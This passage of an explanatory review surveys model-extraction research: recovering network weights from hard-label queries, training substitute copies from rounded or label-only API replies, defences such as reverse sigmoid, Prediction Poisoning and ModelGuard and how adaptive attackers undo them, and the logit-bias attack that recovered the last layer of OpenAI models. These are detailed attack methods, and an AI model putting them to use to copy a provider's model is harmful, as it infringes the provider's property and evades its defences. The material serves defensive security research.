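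Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. The method requires observing every unit switch at least once, but some units in trained networks are on for almost every input. The number of queries needed to observe one of them switching grows exponentially with depth. A unit that is always off can be left out because it never affects the output, but leaving out a unit that is always on makes the copy of every later layer wrong.

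An attacker can recover a unit that almost never switches off from its effect on the next layer. While the unit is on, it passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights affect the next layer's kinks (the points where that layer's units switch on or off), which are easier to find. The copy may differ from the original on the extremely rare inputs that would switch the unit off.

The other obstacle was finding the signs. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found them by following the decision boundary away from a bend and measuring the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. They needed between 100 and 1,000 bends per unit. For trained networks, they read the directions and switches from inside the model instead of estimating them through queries.

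In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) developed a method that gets the signs from bends in the decision boundary that the attacker has already collected. The method compares the angles between a unit's weights and the boundary on the two sides of a bend. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, about 50 bends per unit were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right.

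They then ran the whole attack on four networks, using only labels. The networks classified pictures of handwritten digits or clothing and had four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The table compares the query counts of three attacks:

| Attack | What the API returned | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
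|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, one hidden layer | 64-bit output | 100,480 | 3 million | 30 |
| Noman and colleagues, one hidden layer | about nine decimals | about 3,300 | 7.7 million | 2,300 |
| Ito and colleagues, four hidden layers | label only | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, six hidden layers | label only | about 14,100 | 110 billion | 7.5 million |

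Removing the scores clearly made extraction much more expensive, although the rows don't isolate that effect because the networks also differ in depth and the attacks in quality. At Amazon's 2016 price, the label-only attacks would cost about $530,000 and $11 million, even though the networks had fewer than 15,000 parameters. The attacks used nearly all their queries to collect bends. The calculations afterwards took between two minutes and about an hour and a half.

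The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. These inputs were random noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes, so agreement on real images could differ. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers, and that the network computes with high precision. An API that accepts only ordinary image files would make it much harder to locate a bend accurately.

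Researchers are extending label-only attacks to other types of network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) and *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attack convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attacks recurrent networks, which process sequences. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks whose units compute something other than max(0, z).

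### Networks that compute in 16 bits

Many commercial models compute in fewer than 64 bits. If the network uses a 16-bit format, its outputs have only two or three reliable digits, even if the API doesn't round them. Each layer also adds rounding errors, so the output is not exactly a straight line between kinks.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) argues that query attacks don't work on its larger convolutional models, which compute in 16 bits, because the attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and small or simple networks. The paper is about recovering weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, and it makes this argument in its review of earlier work without testing it.

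By then, researchers were already studying lower precision. In *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), Abad, Carlet and colleagues tested ReLU networks in float64, float32 and float16, and found that using all of a network's outputs gives better estimates of the weights than using just one. *Finite-precision error analysis of cryptanalytic model extraction* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines how rounding errors grow during an attack.

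The strongest evidence comes from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026). A transformer block is the unit that language models repeat many times. It contains an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In the paper's attack, each token is a list of up to 256 numbers. The attacker chooses these numbers freely and receives the block's full output for the last token, a list of the same length.

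The attack recovers the block in stages:

1. The attacker sends sequences in which the last token is all zeros. Attention then gives every token the same weight, which makes its overall effect easy to measure.
2. They send single tokens. There is nothing for attention to choose between, so they can calculate what reaches the feed-forward network and recover its weights.
3. They use the recovered feed-forward network to work backwards from the block's outputs to the attention layer's outputs, and separate the parts of attention that work in parallel.
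4. They adjust all the parameters together until the copy fits the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

Like the adapted attack on rounded outputs, this attack avoids relying on tiny differences. Some stages need the curvature of the output, and measuring it from neighbouring queries divides any rounding error by the square of the distance between them. At a distance of 0.01, an error of 0.002 would become about 20. For one of the two types of feed-forward network, Zheng, Chen and Dong therefore train a larger network on widely spaced queries and calculate the curvature from that network's weights.

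They ran the attack 72 times, on blocks with between about 2,100 and 1.05 million parameters, and it succeeded every time. The table shows the largest error in the copy's output for each format, next to the largest relative gap between neighbouring numbers in that format:

| Format | Largest output error | Largest relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| float32 | 0.00000055 | 0.00000012 |
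| float16 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| bfloat16 | 0.82% | 0.78% |

In the 16-bit formats, the copy's output error was about as large as the gap between neighbouring numbers. An attacker could hardly do better, because the target's own outputs are no more accurate. The recovered weights were less accurate. In the largest bfloat16 block with ReLU units, the worst unit's weights were off by 3%, and in the smallest by 9%. So low precision kept the attacker from recovering the exact weights, but not from making a copy that behaves almost identically.

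Precision made little difference to the number of queries. The largest blocks took between 268,000 and 368,000 queries, less than one query for every two parameters. But each reply contained 256 numbers, so the attacker received at least 65 numbers per parameter. A classifier that returns one score with two decimals reveals far less per query.

This experiment is far from an attack on a commercial language model. The blocks had random weights instead of trained ones, and the attack covered one block at a time, without the positional encoding that language models normally use to represent word order. The attacker also knew the architecture and could feed in arbitrary vectors, while customers of a language-model API normally send text and see only the model's final output.

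The result also doesn't directly refute the claim in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which was about convolutional networks. But it undermines one reason given for that claim, because 16-bit arithmetic alone didn't stop the extraction of a block with a million parameters.

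## Does rounding stop someone from training a copy on the answers?

Rounding does little against an attacker who trains a substitute model. In published tests, copies trained on scores rounded to two decimals were about as accurate as copies trained on full scores. Rounding to one decimal lowered their accuracy by 0.4 to 8 percentage points. Even a copy trained only on labels is often good enough to use, which also limits what more elaborate defences can achieve.

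### How a substitute model learns

The attacks on logistic regressions and ReLU networks worked backwards from the replies to the target's parameters. Substitute training ignores those parameters. The attacker takes a different model, often a public one that someone has already trained on other data, and teaches it to give the same replies. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

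1. The attacker collects or generates inputs. These don't need labels, so photographs from the web will do for an image classifier.
2. They send the inputs to the API and record each reply, whether it contains scores or only a label.
3. They adjust the new model's parameters until its outputs differ as little as possible, on average, from the recorded replies.

For classifiers, the usual measure of the difference between the API's scores and the copy's is cross-entropy, −Σₖ yₖ ln qₖ, where yₖ is the score the API returned for class k and qₖ is the copy's score. Each training step pushes the copy's logit for class k in proportion to yₖ − qₖ.

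Suppose a mail service sorts emails into spam, newsletters and personal mail, and gives one email scores of 0.6241, 0.3412 and 0.0347. At one decimal, the API returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, which the attacker rescales to add up to 1. An untrained copy gives each class a score of 1/3, so the three kinds of reply push it as follows:

| Reply | Target for spam | Target for newsletter | Target for personal | Push on the three logits |
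|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.6241 | 0.3412 | 0.0347 | +0.29, +0.01, −0.30 |
| One decimal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | +0.33, 0, −0.33 |
| Label only | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |

Training on the one-decimal reply has almost the same effect on the copy as training on the full scores. The label alone gives the copy the most important information, the API's chosen class. But it treats "newsletter" and "personal" as equally wrong, so the copy doesn't learn that this email looks rather like a newsletter. The copy can still learn this from other emails, because a slightly more newsletter-like email will get the label "newsletter", and a copy that fits both labels has to put its boundary between the two emails.

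Training a copy also averages out the rounding errors, as least squares did in the attack on logistic regression, but the copy needs much less precision than that attack did. Rounding to one decimal changes a score by about 0.03 on average. If the errors are independent, their average over 100 similar emails is only about 0.003. The copy only has to give the right class the highest score, so an error that small matters only when two classes are nearly tied.

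The label leaves out more information when the target model is less confident. It contains nearly all the information in the scores if the top score is 0.98, but omits most of it if the model spreads its scores over dozens of classes.

### Tests with fewer decimals

*Knockoff Nets* (2018), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, tested rounding against a fairly realistic attack. The attacker sent each of four image classifiers up to 60,000 photographs from large public collections, without knowing what the classifier was for. One classifier recognised 256 kinds of object (the Caltech256 dataset) with 78.8% accuracy, and a copy trained on randomly chosen photographs reached 75.4%. Another recognised 200 species of bird with 76.5% accuracy, and its copy reached 68.0%, although more than 90% of the species were missing from the attacker's photographs.

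The researchers then reduced the detail in the replies of the Caltech256 classifier:

| What the API returned | Share of the original accuracy |
|---|---|
| All scores, two decimals | 99% |
| Top five scores | 96% |
| Top two scores | 91% |
| Label only | 76% to 84% |

"Original accuracy" here probably means the accuracy of a copy trained on full scores, because that copy reached only about 96% of the target's accuracy. Either way, two-decimal rounding was the weakest of these defences.

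The same paper copied a commercial API that reports facial characteristics. The queries cost $30, and the copies performed 76% to 82% as well as the API.

Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, gave the attacker no photographs at all. Their attack starts with images of random noise and trains a first copy on the replies. It then picks a random set of class scores and alters a noise image until the copy returns roughly those scores. These new images go to the API, the copy trains on the replies, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times. People can't recognise anything in the resulting images, but the copies learn from them. All the targets had ten classes:

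| Target | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from two decimals | Copy from the top score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) | 91.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 95.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding to two decimals made three of the copies less than a percentage point worse, while the copy of the digit classifier improved by almost five points. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty from rounding sometimes helps training slightly, but random variation between training runs could explain the gain just as well.

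They also tried rounding to between zero and five decimals on the digits and the Japanese characters. Rounding to two or more decimals had no effect. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack without stopping it, and with no decimals the copies were still over 80% accurate. Rounding that severe turns any score below 0.5 into 0, so some replies may not have contained a label.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that an attacker who invents the inputs needs about 120 million queries, costing $30,000, for the simpler datasets, and 750 million, costing $187,500, for CIFAR10. An attacker with suitable photographs needs only a tiny fraction as many queries.

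The most useful test of one-decimal rounding is by Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, because it includes targets with many classes. The attacker sent 50,000 photographs and knew the target's architecture:

| Target | Classes | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from one decimal | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
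| Birds (CUB200) | 200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 63.3% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 63.6% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 83.5% |

Rounding harmed the copy of the bird classifier most, probably because few of the attacker's photographs showed birds. A bird classifier given a picture of a teapot may spread its scores thinly over many species, and rounding turns every score below 0.05 into 0.0. This erases the small differences between the scores. *Knockoff Nets* shows that copies learn a lot from those differences, even when the picture contains no bird.

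Rounding also reduced the copy's fidelity (its agreement with the target) slightly more than its accuracy on three of the four datasets. Rounding to one decimal lowered accuracy by 5 points and fidelity by 7 in the strongest attack on the bird classifier.

### How much is the label worth?

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 photographs and compared copies trained on full scores with copies trained on labels. They write that rounding also makes copies worse, but report no figures for it.

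| Target | Classes | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues conclude that withholding scores helps a lot when there are 200 classes or more, and little or not at all when there are fewer. Their CIFAR10 result doesn't fit this, because the copy lost more than 17 points on a ten-class problem, while the copy of the 43-class traffic-sign model lost less than one.

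These results also look too favourable to the defender. For the bird classifier, Tang and colleagues got 49.1% from labels with half as many queries, compared with 18.0% here. Even with full scores, the CIFAR10 copy here was 17 points worse than the one in Atli and colleagues' main experiment. How the attacker trains the copy seems to matter as much as what the API returns.

The attacker's choice of inputs can matter even more. When Atli and colleagues used photographs of retinas to copy the other four classifiers, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. But the API's owner can't control this choice, and an attacker who knows what the API does will pick better photographs.

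### Attacks that rounding does hurt

Coarse replies are a bigger problem for attacks that depend on small changes in the score. An attacker without photographs may want to estimate the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which altering an image changes the target's answer most. They can do this from the change in score between two nearly identical images. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), by Truong, Maini and colleagues, uses such estimates to train a generator that produces the queries.

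Rounding hides small changes in the output, as it did in the attack on neural-network weights. The attacker can again compare inputs that are farther apart, but the slope may change between them.

ES Attack avoids the problem by using the copy's gradients instead of the target's. The attacker can compute the copy's gradients exactly because the copy is on their own computer. The API's replies only have to be accurate enough to train the copy, which explains why two decimals sufficed.

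Tang and colleagues also tested an attack called JBDA-TR, which starts with 1,000 real images and generates more by altering them. One-decimal rounding lowered the accuracy of its Caltech256 copy from 63.2% to 44.9%, a far bigger drop than with 50,000 photographs. Slightly different images often get the same rounded reply, so the copy probably learned less from the extra queries. Correcting for the rounding raised the accuracy to 54.8%. But even without a defence, this attack was much weaker than the one with photographs, so an attacker with enough photographs would have no reason to use it.

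### Distorting scores on purpose

Rounding errors are accidental, and they tend to cancel out. A provider could instead choose errors that mislead the copy as much as possible. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this:

- Reverse sigmoid, which Lee, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), changes each score by an amount that depends on the score itself. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1 and keeps the top class on top.
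- Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, mix the true scores with a false set, chosen to push the copy's training in as wrong a direction as possible.
- Adaptive Misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, gives wrong answers to inputs that don't look like the data the model was built for, and leaves the rest mostly alone.
- ModelGuard-W, one of two defences by Tang and colleagues, searches for the most damaging change to the scores that stays within a set limit and keeps the top class.
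- ModelGuard-S, the other one, groups similar sets of scores and returns the same reply for the whole group.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) gives the formula for Prediction Poisoning as y′ = (1 − α)f + αη, where f is the true set of scores, η is the false set and α is the strength of the defence. If the true scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the false ones are 0, 0 and 1, and α is 0.3, the API returns 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. The label is still right, but a copy trained on these scores learns that the third class was a close second, when its true score was the lowest.

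*MISLEADER* (2025) goes further and replaces the model that answers queries with an ensemble of distilled models, which are new models trained on the original's outputs.

A fair comparison of these defences needs a common measure of how much they affect users. Tang and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all the scores in a reply, which comes to 0.54 in the example above and cannot exceed 2 for a valid set of scores. They set most of the defences so that this distortion was at most about 1 in any reply. On the three datasets with 100 or more classes, the worst reply under one-decimal rounding also had a distortion of 1. The typical reply probably changed much less, since a confident score such as 0.97 only becomes 1.0, so the comparison is a little unfair to rounding.

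The table shows how accurate the Caltech256 copies were. Besides an attacker who simply trains on the replies, it includes two who know the defence and try to undo it:

| Defence | Largest distortion | Plain training | Trained network undoes the defence | Lookup table undoes the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| One decimal | 1.00 | 79.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 1.01 | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% |
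| Prediction Poisoning | 1.00 | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 2.00 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 1.00 | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 1.00 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Label only | 1.99 | 72.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% |

Rounding was the weakest defence against plain training, and ModelGuard-W was the strongest. Prediction Poisoning also did well, which fits the original paper's report that it multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85. That paper had described passive defences, such as truncating the scores, as ineffective.

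One kind of adaptive attacker trains small models, applies the known defence to their outputs, and then trains another network to turn the distorted scores back into the original ones. This undid most of the effect of Prediction Poisoning and over half that of reverse sigmoid, but against rounding it made the copy worse. Rounding merges different scores into one, so there is no unique original to restore. If a distortion instead gives each set of scores a different reply, someone who knows how to reverse it can recover the original scores.

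The second kind of attacker builds a large table of possible scores and what the defence would turn each into, then looks up the API's reply and averages all the scores that could have produced it. In this test, every defence except ModelGuard-S and label-only replies failed almost completely. But Tang and colleagues couldn't build a table of all possible scores, so they filled it with scores close to the true ones. A real attacker doesn't know the true scores, so these results probably overstate the danger. The trained network's results, obtained without this help, are enough to show that reverse sigmoid and Prediction Poisoning can be overcome.

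### Smarter rounding

ModelGuard-S is itself a kind of rounding. Ordinary rounding uses a fixed grid and treats each score separately, while ModelGuard-S rounds the whole set of scores to one of a growing list of reference replies:

1. The service keeps a separate list for each label.
2. When a query arrives, the service computes the true scores and goes through the list for their top label in order.
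3. It returns the first reference reply within the allowed distortion.
4. If there is none, the service returns the true scores and adds them to the end of the list.

The fixed order ensures that the same query always gets the same reply. In a version that returned the closest reference reply instead, 2,335 of 50,000 replies on Caltech256 changed when the attacker repeated all the queries, because the list had grown. For those queries, averaging the old and new replies brought the attacker about a third closer to the true scores.

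Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any attacker can reconstruct the scores. For N replies with C scores each, the expected total squared error is at least

(NC/2πe) × exp(2h/(NC)),

where h is the uncertainty (entropy) about the true scores that remains once the attacker has seen the replies. For a single score that could lie anywhere within a rounding step, h is ln δ, and the limit is about δ²/17. That is slightly below the δ²/12 error of an attacker who always guesses the middle of the step. At one decimal, the typical error is therefore at least 0.024.

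The guarantee is weaker than it looks. A logistic regression has so few parameters that h keeps falling as replies accumulate, so the attacker can eventually recover the digits that rounding removed. A substitute model can tolerate an error of 0.024 in most scores.

### Why keeping the label limits every defence

A defence that never changes the top class reveals the model's label in every reply, so an attacker who suspects that the scores are misleading can discard them and train on the labels alone. On Caltech256, this gives a copy with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 56.0% for a copy trained directly on the scores returned under the ModelGuard-W defence. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes the same objection to reverse sigmoid.

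An attacker can also get more information from labels by sending several slightly rotated or shifted versions of each photograph and averaging the answers. If the API labels three of four versions "heron" and one "stork", the attacker has a rough score of 0.75 for heron. This raised the accuracy of the label-only Caltech256 copy to 75.8%, but required several times as many queries.

The strongest label-only attack therefore shows the most that any label-preserving defence could have achieved in these tests:

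| Target | Best copy without a defence | Best copy with one decimal | Best copy from labels | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 7.2 points |
| Birds (CUB200) | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 18.0 points |
| CIFAR100 | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 4.8 points |
| CIFAR10 | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 1.7 points |

On CIFAR10, a provider can gain almost nothing by changing the scores, however cleverly it does so. Better label-only attacks would shrink the numbers in the last column further.

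ModelGuard-S can't be safer than label-only replies, because an attacker can reduce its replies to labels. Tang and colleagues report that the best copy of the Caltech256 classifier reached 75.2% against ModelGuard-S and 75.8% against label-only replies, but the attack that reached 75.8% would work against ModelGuard-S too. The same applies to the CIFAR100 and CIFAR10 results. The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that honest users still get some information about confidence. With a distortion limit of 0.75 or less, they could use its top score to tell a familiar image from an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time, while a label alone would do no better than chance.

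A provider has to give some wrong answers to push a copy's accuracy below what an attacker can get from labels alone. Adaptive Misinformation does this. It lowered the accuracy of a copied bird classifier trained on labels from 49.1% to 27.3%, while the service's own accuracy on ordinary bird pictures fell by only one percentage point. Stronger settings reduce the service's accuracy more. In CIFAR10 tests in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the protected model's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 85.1% at the highest setting.

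The defence also relies on the attacker's inputs looking unusual. Atli and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what an API does can collect suitable images and send queries that look like any other customer's. The service then couldn't mislead the attacker without also misleading ordinary customers.

Returning some wrong labels at random is not very effective either. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) copied models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, using only a limited number of predicted classes. The paper tested a service that changed 10% of its predictions at random and concluded that its attack is hard to defend against, even when the defence makes the service noticeably less accurate.

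### Copying a language model from its text

Substitute training also works on language models, where developers usually call it distillation. The attacker sends prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to predict each token of those answers from the text before it. A chat service that returns only text has no scores to round. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which can reveal part of the weights, but distillation doesn't need them.

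Each token in a language model's answer is a kind of label, so a 500-token answer contains 500 labels. These labels can also reveal more than a classifier's, because language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model gives the next token "yes" a probability of 0.74, it will write "yes" in about 74% of its answers to that prompt. This amounts to stochastically rounding the probability to 0 or 1, so averaging enough answers would reveal it.

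An attacker rarely needs to repeat a prompt, because training averages over different prompts, as it does over different photographs. If the provider always returns the most likely token instead of sampling one, the attacker gets only ordinary labels, but these were enough to copy many classifiers.

The campaigns that Anthropic reported involved 16 million interactions. If the average answer had 500 tokens, they would amount to 8 billion labelled examples, one per token. The interactions were spread over about 24,000 accounts, which is only about 670 each, so a limit on each account would have to be quite strict to make much difference.

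Providers can try to change the text itself so that it is less useful for training. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests three such methods, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting. The benchmark collects normal and altered answers to the same prompts and trains a fresh copy on each set with the same settings, so any difference between the copies must come from the altered text. It then compares how capable the copies are and how closely they imitate the target. It scores detection separately, since a provider may be able to prove that someone copied its model without making the copy worse.

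This comparison is hard to make outside the laboratory. A rival will have trained its model on many sources, and only the rival can retrain it without the copied answers to measure their effect.

Altering text has much the same problem as altering scores. A provider can hide or rewrite the reasoning that led to an answer, but customers are paying for the answer itself, and a correct, clearly written answer is also a good training example.

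## What have language-model APIs shown about hiding output values?

In early 2024, researchers copied the last layer of two commercial language models through OpenAI's public API, for $12 or less per model. They used log-probabilities, but a slower version of the attack works when the API returns no numbers, as long as customers can adjust the model's logits. Rounding to two decimals would probably not have stopped the attack. OpenAI and Google responded by restricting which settings customers could combine.

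### Why replies reveal a model's width

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, W, to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector, h, is the model's width (or hidden dimension) and is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size, l. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

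A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Its replies to three prompts are:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14, 1.27 | 3.14 | 1.27 | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| 2 | 0.93, 2.08 | 0.93 | 2.08 | 3.01 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 4.86, 0.33 | 4.86 | 0.33 | 5.19 | 9.39 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can still notice that, in every reply, the logit for "maybe" is the sum of the first two and the logit for "never" is twice the first minus the second. Two numbers determine all four logits, so the replies span only two dimensions. A real model's replies span at most h dimensions, where h is the model's width. Once the attacker has h independent replies, every further reply is a weighted sum of those, so counting the independent replies gives the width.

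Rounding breaks the exact pattern. At one decimal, the first reply becomes 3.1, 1.3, 4.4 and 5.0, but 2 × 3.1 − 1.3 is 4.9, not 5.0. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which the replies vary and measures the variation along each with a singular value. The three replies have singular values of 14.0, 3.6 and 0 before rounding, and 14.0, 3.6 and 0.03 after. The 0.03 comes only from rounding and is about 100 times smaller than the second value, so the width is still clearly two.

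Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192. They looked for the largest relative drop between neighbouring singular values, which gave the width to within one for five of the models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768. Lower precision had hidden only 11 dimensions, which had much smaller singular values than the rest and appeared when they ran the model in float64.

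### Recovering the last layer

The same calculation also recovers most of the information in W. SVD splits Q, the matrix of collected logits with one column per reply, into three matrices, Q = UΣVᵀ. The product UΣ equals W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

The attacker can't determine G because, as with ReLU networks, different parameters can give identical outputs. Carlini and colleagues prove that no set of queries can determine W exactly for the usual transformer designs. In LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million entries and G about 17 million, so the attack determines the equivalent of about 114 million numbers.

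A second method reduces the unknown part to about h²/2 numbers, but its computing time can grow with the sixth power of h. The researchers demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

SVD can also reveal which of two common normalisation steps a model uses just before its last layer. If the model uses LayerNorm, the replies span one fewer dimension once the attacker subtracts the average reply from each one. This test worked on two of OpenAI's models. It depends on a single small singular value, so it is probably more sensitive to rounding than measuring the width is. The researchers had to adjust the test for open models that ran below 32-bit precision.

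None of this gives an attacker a working copy of the model. In a blog post about their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers write that the attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, because a single nonlinear step between layers stops it from working. In the paper, they see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

### Reaching logits that the API doesn't return

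Production APIs don't return a logit for every token. At the time, OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also had a setting called logit bias that let customers add a number to a token's logit before the model computed probabilities. Developers use it to ban certain words or make others more likely. OpenAI accepted biases from −100 to 100 for up to 300 tokens per query.

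An attacker can use logit bias to push any token into the top five:

1. They send a prompt without a bias and note the most likely token, R.
2. They send it again with a large bias, B, on four other tokens, which then appear in the top five along with R.
3. For each of these tokens, i, they compute the difference between the original logits, z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B, where y stands for the returned log-probabilities.
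4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next four tokens.

Suppose B is 20 and the API returns −9.4 for R and −1.4 for token i. The original logits then differ by −9.4 + 1.4 + 20 = 12. The biases also change the total that the softmax divides by, but this shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the attacker needs 25,000 queries per prompt to get every logit. Measuring only the model's width, h, takes fewer queries because the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough. Carlini and colleagues saved more queries by making the model repeat one token many times, since each repetition came with its own list of log-probabilities.

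### The test on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in the recovered weights | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
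| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The confirmation makes the test stronger evidence than most extraction experiments, which use models the researchers trained themselves.

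The researchers measured the errors in the recovered weights after choosing the G that best matched the true weights, which a real attacker couldn't do. A model with random weights has an error of about 0.02 by the same measure, roughly 30 times that of the babbage copy.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found almost the same attack in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full replies from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 corrupted replies would explain the excess. Known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they suggested a similar size for gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI hasn't published the width, so outsiders can't check the guess.

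Finlayson and colleagues also had to handle an API that gave slightly different answers to the same query. They treated it as several copies of the model, with each query going to one at random, and identified each copy by the exact gap between the values for its two most likely tokens. Rounding would make the copies harder to tell apart, although copies that differ by less than the rounding step would also distort the measurement less.

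They think the leak could also help customers check which model an API is really running. A model's replies fill a particular h-dimensional space, which changes when its weights do. In their tests, this space distinguished one saved version of a small open model from the versions just before and after it.

### What happens when the API hides every digit

If a provider removes log-probabilities but keeps logit bias, an attacker can still see which token the model outputs. With randomness turned off, this is always the token with the highest logit. The attacker raises the bias on another token until the model outputs that one instead, and the bias at the switch equals the gap between the two logits. The same threshold search recovers rounded scores from simple classifiers, but there the attacker varies an input feature instead of the bias.

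Searching for one token at a time is slow. A better method biases many tokens at once, so that each reply shows that the winner's biased logit is at least as high as all the others. The attacker combines these inequalities into a range for each logit and chooses the next biases to make the winner as unpredictable as possible. Carlini and colleagues measured how precisely each method recovers logits:

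| Method | What the API returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens compared with a reference token | Top five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, without a reference token | Top five log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 on one token | Top log-probability only | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| One-token search | Chosen token only | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Search with many biased tokens | Chosen token only | 15.7 | 5.4 |
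| The same, with better-chosen biases | Chosen token only | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Hiding all the numbers reduced the best precision from 23 bits to 18 and raised the number of queries about 15-fold, but it didn't end the leak. The researchers used only the first method against OpenAI's models, so the costs of the others on a production system are estimates.

The attack works so well without numbers because the choice of token carries a lot of information. If the attacker biases 300 tokens and one of them wins, the reply can carry log₂(300) ≈ 8.2 bits, more than a two-decimal score. By the same counting argument as for simple models, finding logits in a range of width B to within ε by biasing N tokens at a time takes at least

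log₂(B/ε)/log₂(N)

queries per logit, if the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. For B = 100, N = 300 and 18 bits, this comes to 3.0, so the best attack, at 3.7, is already close to the limit. Real logits aren't spread evenly, and Carlini and colleagues expect that an attacker who used this fact could do better.

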